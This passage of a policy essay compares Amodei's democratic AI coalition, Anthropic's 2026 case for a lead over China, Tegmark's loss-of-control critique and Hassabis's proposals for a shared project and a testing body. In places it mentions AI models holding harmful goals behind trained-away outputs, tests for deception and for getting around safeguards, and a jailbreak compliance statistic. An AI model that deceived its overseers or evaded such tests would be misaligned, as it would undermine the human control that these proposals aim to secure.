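Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that nobody would get to use the lead, because the race would end with humans losing control of AI.

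Tegmark writes that Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" means racing to build AGI. Tegmark thinks that if the United States and its allies do this, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will neglect safety to go faster. He thinks somebody will then build AGI before anybody knows how to control it. In his view, companies have mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which does not stop the models from having harmful goals. He adds that the first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and that research on controlling such combinations has hardly begun.

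Tegmark calls the race to build powerful AI a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either finishes. If he is right, the AI would hold the military superiority that Amodei's plan intends for the coalition, and the coalition could neither threaten its rivals with that superiority nor offer them a share of AI's benefits.

Amodei agrees that developers could lose control of such systems, but he is more optimistic that they will not. The objection still damages his plan more than it damages Aschenbrenner's, because Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for a safety pause, while Amodei mentions no such pause in his passage on the entente or in his essay on DeepSeek. If he added one, the coalition would need a lead long enough to cover it, and "even just a temporary" advantage might not last long enough.

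Tegmark's prediction about control is an expert's judgement, and he does not prove it. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because a company with a real one would share it so that, if a rival won the race, the rival's AGI would be controlled rather than take over the world. But a company could have reasons to keep a real plan secret. A method for controlling AI might also help a rival build it faster, and in Amodei's view a well-controlled AGI in the hands of an autocracy would be a disaster too.

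Tegmark proposes that, instead of forming an entente, countries build as much "tool AI" as they like, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in any given hour, and AGI developers would have to offer similar guarantees before going ahead. Tegmark thinks that the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest. They would then have reason to start "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" so that companies could not escape to countries with weak governments. His alternative also involves coercion, but of weaker states rather than China.

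### Whether a rival would stop without a leader

A defender of the entente can reply that American restraint would not stop China, even if Tegmark is right that China will race if the United States does. A government that thinks it can win has little reason to accept limits, and one that is behind might treat an American pause as a chance to catch up. On this view, a rival will negotiate seriously only when it faces a leader it cannot overtake. Tegmark has elsewhere described people who think superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own side should build it.

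The history of nuclear weapons gives this reply little support. The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan in 1946, despite the American monopoly, and it tested its own bomb within three years. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Amodei could answer that the American lead in 1946 was too small to be decisive. But then the coalition would have to pass through a dangerous period in which its lead frightens its adversaries but is not yet large enough to make them give in.

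The entente can work only if the coalition can control its AI or is willing to wait until it can. The coalition's lead must also survive copying and espionage, and its adversaries must respond to a growing gap by bargaining rather than racing harder or attacking. Tegmark has to assume that the problem of controlling AI will remain unsolved even if the leader has time to work on it, that Chinese leaders will believe this, and that regulators can tell tool AI from AGI.

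Tegmark's argument also depends on his view that a delay of a couple of decades would do little harm, because tool AI can deliver most of what people want from AI. But Amodei expects the great medical advances to come from systems that run research programmes by themselves for weeks, and Tegmark's standards might well keep those systems off the market.

One reader of Tegmark's post thought the whole dispute depended on whether loss of control was more likely and more dangerous than nearly eternal authoritarian rule. This reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. That guess, if correct, would explain why Amodei accepts the risks of racing.

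Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 30. Racing is then the better choice if losing control is less than three times as bad as lasting authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction, and that even the worst regimes eventually fall, will consider losing control far more than three times as bad and reject the race. Tegmark would also dispute the numbers. If racing raises the chance of losing control by 40 points rather than 10, it is the worse choice even for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

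### If the democracies stop being democratic

The proposal depends on a victorious coalition remaining democratic, but Amodei does not say which countries count as democracies, who decides, or what happens to a member that stops being one. The United States would be the hardest case because it has most of the chips and the leading developers, so the other members could not expel it without giving up their lead.

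Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, raises this objection in criticizing a later essay in which Amodei again recommends an entente. Its writer calls his view of international relations, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, shockingly simplistic. The writer also accuses him of working to hand a terrible power to the American military under a president who had just invaded another country. The language is polemical, but the objection applies whatever one thinks of that president, because Amodei's plan would give a military advantage to whoever governs the member states, including leaders not yet elected.

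Anthropic has not trusted even a democratic government with every use of its models. Amodei warned in *Machines of Loving Grace* that surveillance is one of an autocrat's main tools, and the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed that an elected government might want surveillance too.

Amodei recognises that the struggle between democracy and autocracy also happens within countries. He hopes that AI will make courts more impartial, help citizens find common ground and monitor violations of their rights. But he calls these "somewhat vague ideas" and is less confident in them than in his predictions about medicine. The coalition he proposes might achieve military superiority long before any of these ideas worked.

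Voters and courts can remove bad leaders, which is a good argument for preferring that a coalition of imperfect democracies, rather than a one-party state, hold such power. It is a weaker argument for making the coalition's lead permanent. If a democracy with many strong rivals turns authoritarian, other countries can resist it. In an "eternal 1991" they could not, and AI might have made it easier for the government to watch and control its own citizens. The coalition could reduce this danger by spreading its chips and models among several members and giving each a veto over their military use. Amodei proposes no such rule, and the United States, which would have the most to give up, might not accept one.

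## Anthropic's 2026 case for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China

Amodei's 2024 entente proposal did not specify how far ahead the democracies had to be. In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that American models should be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. The paper came out between two long essays by Amodei, published in January and June. In all three texts, the main way to get the lead is for the United States to keep advanced chips away from China. The purpose of the lead differs from text to text, and Amodei comes close to telling China how it could regain access to the chips only in the June essay.

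### January: limits on the winning side

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use powerful AI to seize or keep power. They were, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He wrote that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel people are willing to be, but an AI might have no such limits. He also wrote that a country could overpower rivals that lacked comparable AI. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought AI might overcome even nuclear deterrence, for example by disabling the satellites that detect missile launches.

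Amodei was mainly worried about a Chinese lead, but a Chinese official who believed his argument would fear an American lead for the same reason.

Dario Amodei wanted to arm democracies with AI, but to have them use it for national defence only in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He found fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear was that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

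Amodei would allow much more against foreign autocracies. He wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and gave this as one reason Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied intelligence and defence agencies. The phrase could cover anything from helping dissidents to sabotaging computer systems. Such sabotage would be brute force rather than coercion, because he attached no demand to it.

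According to unconfirmed reports in 2026, Anthropic engineers had worked on offensive cyber operations with the National Security Agency, the United States' electronic espionage agency. If the reports are accurate, the work is consistent with the January essay, whose firmest limits concern what a government does to its own people. It would also mean that Anthropic had gone beyond denying inputs to a rival and was helping a state break into foreign systems. Whether that amounted to sabotage of a rival's AI would depend on the targets.

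Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to warn about AI companies, which have the data centres, the best models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability. He did not say who would punish a company that broke such a promise. In the May paper's good scenario, a small number of American laboratories lead the world in AI, so Anthropic is asking the government to protect a lead that is partly its own.

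The January essay also contains the clearest statement of what a lead is for. Amodei thought it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He did not think the buffer could last longer than that, because China would eventually make its own chips.

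### May: a lead to "lock in"

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds. In the first, Congress and the White House tighten chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028, with the lead still growing. If an American company releases a breakthrough model that year, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies hardly compete for customers outside a few autocracies. In the second world, the government leaves loopholes in the controls open. China's models are a few months behind, but China puts AI to use faster than the United States does and sells cheap data centres to much of the developing world.

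In Anthropic's second scenario, the bad one, China is roughly as far behind as it is today, which most estimates from late 2026 put at about half a year. The scenario is bad because AI will be far more powerful by 2028, and a lead of a few months might not be enough to offset faster adoption in China.

Anthropic first wants the government to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South East Asia, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also wants the government to punish distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that in February Anthropic accused three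 Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Finally, Anthropic wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that other countries do not come to depend on China's.

The Decoder points out that the paper appeared on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls. The paper was an attempt to influence that debate, and its choice to present just two futures is best read as part of that attempt.

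Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the size of the proposed lead. At the current rate of 14 points a year, 12 to 24 months is 14 to 28 points, while today's gap of six and a half months is about 8. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would have put the best Chinese model between 146 and 160 at that time. These figures assume a constant rate of progress. If progress doubled in speed, a 12-month lead would be worth 28 points. Index points also don't show whether a lead is decisive, because nobody knows how many it takes to find an enemy's submarines or break into its power grid.

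Anthropic seems to be asking for something fairly close to a decisive lead, judging by a comparison Amodei made in June. He wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A lead of 12 to 24 months is shorter, but Anthropic describes it as growing.

### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, is the source of these figures. It multiplies the computing power of each company's chips by the number the company is likely to make. McGuire took the computing power of the chips from roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025, and assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026 and about 10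 million in 2027.

He made two estimates of Huawei's chip output, and Anthropic used the one more generous to China, though the other would have suited its case better. That generous estimate has Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double his middle estimate. By the middle estimate, Huawei's output is less than 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1%. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

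The drop from 4% to 2% depends entirely on the quality of the chips. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 30% as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 and 40% as many in 2027, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still falls further behind. The forecast therefore depends on the two companies' roadmaps, and Huawei has since published a more ambitious one, which according to Epoch AI puts more computing power into each chip and links far more chips into one system. Sources also disagree about the quality of the chips already on sale. Feith says that Huawei's 950PR is worse than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places it between the H100 and the newer H200.

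Huawei's output is also a poor measure of China's compute, because Chinese companies use legally bought chips, smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all these sources total the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but the true number could range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI compute.

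Anthropic also says the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls, but this figure is harder to check because Anthropic credits it only to "one study". Other estimates vary widely. IFP put the American advantage in chips made during 2026 at 21 to 49 times if China received no American chips, depending on the number format used to compare them. With unlimited sales of the H200, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. 80,000 Hours thinks the United States already has 16 times China's computing power, which is more than the figure Anthropic cites for tighter controls. These estimates evidently count different things, such as one year's production, all the chips in use, or the chips that AI companies can get.

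Anthropic does not show how an 11-fold compute advantage would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the lead can be roughly estimated. Suppose China can use the same methods as the United States but has one eleventh of the compute. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of four each year. McGuire reports that the compute needed for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold each year since 2018. The time China needs to reach today's American frontier then depends on how fast its compute grows.

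| Growth in China's compute | Time to reach today's American frontier |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Doubles every year | 14 months |
| 4.2 times every year | 10 months |

So an 11-fold advantage could produce the lead Anthropic wants, but only if China's compute grows more slowly than the largest training runs do. By the same calculation, halving China's compute would add only three to six months to the lead.

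The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, is less optimistic about what compute can do. *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will stay only three to six months behind even though the United States has about five times as much compute. This is not surprising, since the calculation above gives nearly seven months for a fivefold advantage at the fastest growth rate. Compute is also spread among many companies in both countries, so the lead depends on how much the best developer in each can put into one model.

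Stopping Chinese developers from copying American ones might matter as much as restricting their access to chips. ChinaTalk estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely, which by itself would meet the 12-month minimum in Anthropic's range. But a ban on distillation is hard to enforce against companies in another country, and their researchers could still read published work or guess how a successful model was made.

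### The chips China would not buy

On 8 December 2025, according to McGuire, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A rule of 13 January allowed American companies to export the chip, and a tariff announced the next day gave the government a quarter of the value, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). That same month, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, up to 890,000 chips could go to China, and sales on that scale would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over what it could otherwise expect in 2026.

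The Chinese government would not let its AI companies buy the chips, which neither side of the American debate had expected. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that American companies had effectively lost the Chinese market. China was still refusing five months after the January rule opened the way to sales of a much better chip than the H20, which it had also refused. McGuire had argued in December that the earlier refusal was almost certainly a tactic to get a better chip, and China may have been holding out for something better still. The simpler explanation is that it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that meant weaker AI for several years.

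The most common objection to the controls is that they push China to become self-sufficient. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall to about 8% in the coming years, from 66% in 2024. It attributes the fall to American restrictions and to pressure on Chinese suppliers to meet as much as 80% of demand. Anthropic replies that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls. China's refusal of the H200 supports this, since China could have remained a customer if it had wanted to. But the controls may have sped the programmes up, because no Chinese company could rely on a supplier that Washington might cut off at any time.

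Chinese AI executives have said openly that the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying restricted chips to China "huge, really huge", and who did not think that imports would slow the country's progress towards making its own. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint. But Chinese officials and state media say the controls are futile, which Anthropic dismisses as a likely attempt to influence American policymakers. That may be right, but the executives have motives too, since they want their own government to let them import chips. Beijing's decision to turn down the H200 is better evidence than either group's statements, because it meant giving up something valuable.

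Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, has made the most thorough criticism of the May paper, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks export controls do long-term harm by speeding up China's own production of advanced chips and reorganising supply chains so that future controls won't work. These harms matter little if AI transforms military power within two years, but a great deal if it takes ten. Amodei would presumably agree about this trade-off, because he expects controls to work for only a few years. But he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away.

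Anthropic claims that a regime could put a new military AI capability into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding expects it to take ten years or more. He has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Ding also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

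This is strong evidence about factories and armies, which have to retrain people and buy equipment, but weaker evidence about hacking, where a new model can be useful on the day it is ready. Using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a single month than in all of 2025. A hostile government could have used the same model to exploit such flaws. One reader of Ding's essay objected that Ding had hardly considered that AI might improve massively in a short time. Ding also unfairly mocks Anthropic for moving its date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. Anthropic wrote that it expected such AI to have arrived by 2028.

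Chan, a China specialist, told a congressional committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Anthropic partly agrees that other things matter, and lists domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability as separate fronts of the competition. But it considers model intelligence the most important front, and an 11-fold advantage in compute would matter most there.

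### Time, rules, deterrence or bargaining

The January essay presents a lead as a way to gain time for safety, a purpose the May paper barely mentions. In the May paper, Anthropic argues that a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, deter aggression, and give the United States leverage over Beijing. It also argues that a close race would make companies on both sides release models with less testing, but it does not say that the leader should use any of its 12 to 24 months to go more slowly. Anthropic took up that idea later in the year, when it supported slowing AI development.

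These purposes conflict. A country that uses nine months of an 18-month lead for safety has nine months left for deterrence and bargaining. A government that values the lead as leverage will be reluctant to give any of it up, particularly if it thinks a longer lead would bring a better deal. Anthropic avoids the conflict by assuming that the lead will keep growing, because a larger lead attracts allies, who enlarge it further. But it also says that the competition has no finish line. If so, the United States may never feel far enough ahead to give up some of its lead.

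Anthropic claims that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, which would reconcile some of these aims if true. It supports such talks and argues that a large lead increases American influence over safety in China. But it gives no example of a rival becoming more cooperative as it fell further behind, and the failure of the Baruch Plan counts against the claim. In the claim's favor, a government with a comfortable lead may find it easier to offer concessions and explain them at home.

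Anthropic also has reason to worry about safety in Chinese laboratories. It cites an official American test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. These figures show that Chinese developers were less careful, but they don't show that a bigger American lead would improve their safety practices, and developers that are far behind might skip even more safety work to catch up.

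In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding cites a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that models AI races. In the model, adding competitors increases the risk at low levels of capability but can reduce it at high levels if teams keep their progress secret. A mathematical model cannot settle the question, but this one shows that fewer competitors are not always safer. Ding adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if inspectors come to rely on chips that can report how their owners use them. The United States could build such features into American chips, but if China runs its AI on Huawei chips, it would have to agree to add them itself.

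### June: the price of staying outside

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws, and that the risks now justified binding regulation. At home, he wanted compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. These rules would legally bind Anthropic as well as its domestic rivals.

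Abroad, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would gradually draw in other countries by making it "more and more attractive" to be a member and "less and less attractive to be outside it". Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, speed up the spread of AI's benefits, and defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. He does not say whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to respond. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it doesn't, the coalition would be able to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

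The mutual defence in this plan is not coercive, since it threatens only attackers. Denying China chips is harder to classify, but in the January and May texts, as in Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, it works as brute force does, because neither text names anything China could do to get the chips. Anthropic expects the lead to bring "favorable terms" and cooperation from Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but never specifies the terms. Any coercion would come later, when a government used the lead to make a demand, which Anthropic leaves that government to choose.

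The June essay does set conditions, since only countries that meet the coalition's standards can join and receive chips. Amodei wants "the costs of remaining outside" to be clear, and a penalty that lasts until the other side complies is compellence in Schelling's sense. He also writes that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but this is hard to reconcile with the standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, including courts or legal panels with some control over autonomous weapons.

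The condition demands so much of China that it hardly works as an offer. The Communist Party would have to give up tools it relies on to stay in power and accept limits on the state that it has always rejected. In January Amodei considered the view that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. If China's leaders thought the coalition believed this, they would not expect complying to bring lasting peace, so they would have little reason to comply. In practice, the policy would weaken China rather than change its behaviour.

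The pressure is much more likely to work on countries in between. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, but in 2025 the United States planned to sell it 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, which McGuire equates to half the AI processing power Huawei produced in China that year. If the coalition told such a country to change its surveillance laws or lose its supply, the country would be worse off than it had expected, so Nozick would call this a threat. Amodei's plan could also embarrass the United States, the coalition's most important member, because it does not yet meet the standards he proposes. He complains that American agencies can still legally buy people's data in bulk and analyse it.

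Denying chips to China also requires coercing companies that are not anyone's rival in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the US government treat remote use of chips as an export. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were or could face civil and criminal penalties, even if they were based abroad, so the bill might threaten a data centre owner in Malaysia more directly than anyone in Beijing. Anthropic also wants to close the remote-access loophole.

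If China refused to join the coalition, it would remain without American chips until it could make enough good ones itself, which Amodei expects to take several years. He describes no penalty beyond exclusion, gives the coalition no deadline, and does not call for attacks on Chinese data centres or chip factories.

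## Hassabis's proposals for a shared international project and a US watchdog

Amodei's coalition would admit China only on terms that China's leaders would almost certainly refuse. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, has long described a different approach, a joint project in which the leading countries and companies take the last steps to AGI together. It would work only if developers willingly gave up their leads. In July 2026 he published a more modest plan for an American body that would test the most capable models before release. Testing would also be voluntary at first, but Hassabis expects the body's verdicts to become binding.

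### What CERN and the IAEA do

Hassabis explains the joint project by comparing it to two existing organisations. CERN, near Geneva, is Europe's particle physics laboratory. Twelve states founded it in 1954, largely because none could afford accelerators like those in the United States on its own. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the laboratory's governing council. Their physicists share its machines, the largest of which is a collider 27 kilometres around. The founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

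The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks countries' own nuclear programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, cameras, seals and samples. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within one to three months. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help.

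A joint AGI project modeled on CERN would end the race among its members, because they would all share the result, but it would not restrain anyone who stayed outside. Hassabis therefore also wants an inspection agency. The IAEA is an awkward model for one, because its strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China are allowed to keep their nuclear weapons and can choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. Almost all frontier AI comes from those two countries, so an AI inspection agency with the same exemptions would miss most frontier development. Each country can also veto any action by the Security Council.

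### From joint safety research to joint AGI

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Hassabis told the Guardian that governments should begin with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He wanted this to be followed eventually by an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research, and perhaps one day by an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. Companies could have kept competing while the CERN-like laboratory did its research.

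By early 2025 Hassabis wanted "a kind of CERN for AGI", in which researchers from many countries would work together on the most advanced systems. A body like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. He imagined a sort of technical United Nations above both, through which many countries would decide how to use the results. The joint project would have to replace much of the commercial race, since both aim to build AGI.

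Whether this plan is coercive depends on how the monitor would "deal with" an unsafe project. It might only warn the public, or it might ask states to impose sanctions or shut down a data centre. Hassabis did not say which he meant or who would authorise the response.

Hassabis was already worried that cooperation was failing. When Perrigo (2025) asked him that April, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, what kept him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers" in the final steps to AGI, which he thought might be five to ten years away. Earlier in the interview, he doubted that countries would act together quickly enough on climate change and said he was counting on new technology instead. Someone with those doubts should expect an AGI agreement to be even harder, because a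 country that breaks it might gain a decisive lead.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. He recalled that when he started DeepMind, he had hoped scientists would collaborate in something like CERN as AGI came close. But he said it would be no use for one company, one country or even the whole West to do this without the rest of the world, and that international cooperation was difficult at the moment.

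His answer commits Google to nothing until everyone else has agreed, but it describes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. If most leaders feel as Hassabis does, they need a way to know that the others have really stopped. The inspectorate would then have to come before the joint project, although Hassabis usually presents it as an addition to one.

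On a panel with Hassabis in Davos that week, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the pace of AI would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. This approach would deny China chips instead of seeking its consent, so it would not meet Hassabis's condition that the whole world join.

### OpenAI's version of 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed similar ideas in *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published in May 2023. They suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of an international authority like the IAEA, to limit how fast the most capable AI improves each year.

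The authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured them. OpenAI suggested that companies first follow such rules voluntarily and that individual countries then enforce them. Smaller companies and open-source projects would not need licences or audits for models below the threshold.

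Once countries enforced the rules, developers would be legally required to comply. The inspections would also cover more than pre-release tests do, because inspectors could examine systems that developers had no plans to sell. The post does not describe what would happen to a state that kept inspectors out. According to the post, preventing superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

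The speed limit would shrink the leader's advantage if it applied only to the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, frontier scores rise by about 14 points a year, and China is about 8 points behind. If the authority limited the frontier to 7 points a year while Chinese developers, still below it, continued at 14, they would catch up in a little over a year. A limit on everybody would preserve the American lead, but China would have to agree to stay behind. OpenAI did not say which kind of limit it meant.

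### The framework of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that competition between companies and countries was pushing AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. He was confident that people could solve the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time, and he thought they were not doing so.

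In the essay, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The essay does not mention CERN or the IAEA.

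The AI body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". At first these developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

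| Part of the framework | Does the law compel it? |
|---|---|
| Sharing a model up to 30 days before release | Not at first |
| Passing the tests before deployment in the United States | Yes, once the rule is formal |
| Publishing technical details, vetting key staff and improving security | No, Hassabis would have developers "encouraged" to do so |
| Fixing critical flaws after release | Unclear, he writes that developers would "work with" the body |
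| Slowing development across the industry | Unclear, he speaks of "coordinating" |
| Adopting the standards in other countries | No, he hopes for an international consensus |

Hassabis names no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part or fails a test during the voluntary phase. He expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, which would make taking part attractive. After that phase, a developer whose model failed could not deploy it in the American market. He describes no fines, appeals or procedure for retesting the model.

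The framework also doesn't stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. A company whose model failed the test could still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, and so pull further ahead of its rivals without releasing it. Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among the coming challenges, but a test before release comes too late to prevent this use. Amodei's proposals of 30 November are stricter on this point. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally.

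A 30-day review would delay each model's release to customers by up to a month, but the developer's researchers could keep working during the tests. The order of developers would not change if they all waited equally long. If Chinese developers did not wait, their lag behind US developers in released models, now about six and a half months, would shrink by a one-time amount of up to a month.

Hassabis mentions a slowdown in only one clause, writing that if the situation were serious enough, the arrangement could include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide that it was necessary, on what evidence, how long it would last, or whether a developer could refuse. If developers could refuse, a single refusal might end the slowdown, because the others would fear losing ground. To prevent refusals, the body would need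 a legal power over development that the rest of the framework never gives it.

The FINRA model might also reduce companies' legal risk. American companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to keep them competing. An agreement that a federal agency supervised would probably be safer, especially if Congress approved it. Hassabis does not make this argument, but it is a good reason for companies to want such a body even before it can compel anyone.

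### How foreign developers come in

Hassabis writes that the framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that access to the American market is the only reason he gives foreign developers to submit to American approval.

Access to the American market matters much less to a Chinese developer whose customers are mostly in China than to a French or South Korean developer that wants American customers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that open-weight models raise a separate problem, since nobody can recall the weights after publication. A company could release an untested model in Beijing, and Americans could download it the same day. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host the model,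 but the ban would bind those companies and not the developer.

Such a rule is legal compulsion for anyone who does business in the United States, but it only closes a market to a foreign developer that stays away. By Nozick's test, the rule is a threat to a company that already sells to Americans, because the company would lose customers it expected to keep. By Wertheimer's test, it probably is not a threat, because few people think a foreign company has a right to sell another country a product that has failed a safety test. Hassabis proposes no export ban, sabotage or military action against a state that ignores the body, and his essay does not mention China or chips.

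### Who would give up a lead

The states that founded CERN gave up little by working together, because none of them could have built its machines alone. An AI company that can pay for its own frontier AI has no such financial need to share it. Alphabet, Google's parent, is expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). That is more than a hundred times CERN's annual budget.

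A joint project would appeal most to the developers furthest behind, since they would gain the most knowledge and give up the least. The front-runner would have to hand over its model weights, methods and best researchers, and might get the same share of the result as the others. It would agree only if it feared the race more than it valued winning, or if its government forced it to join. Investors make a voluntary handover harder. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News, and the buyers presumably expect it to profit from its models.

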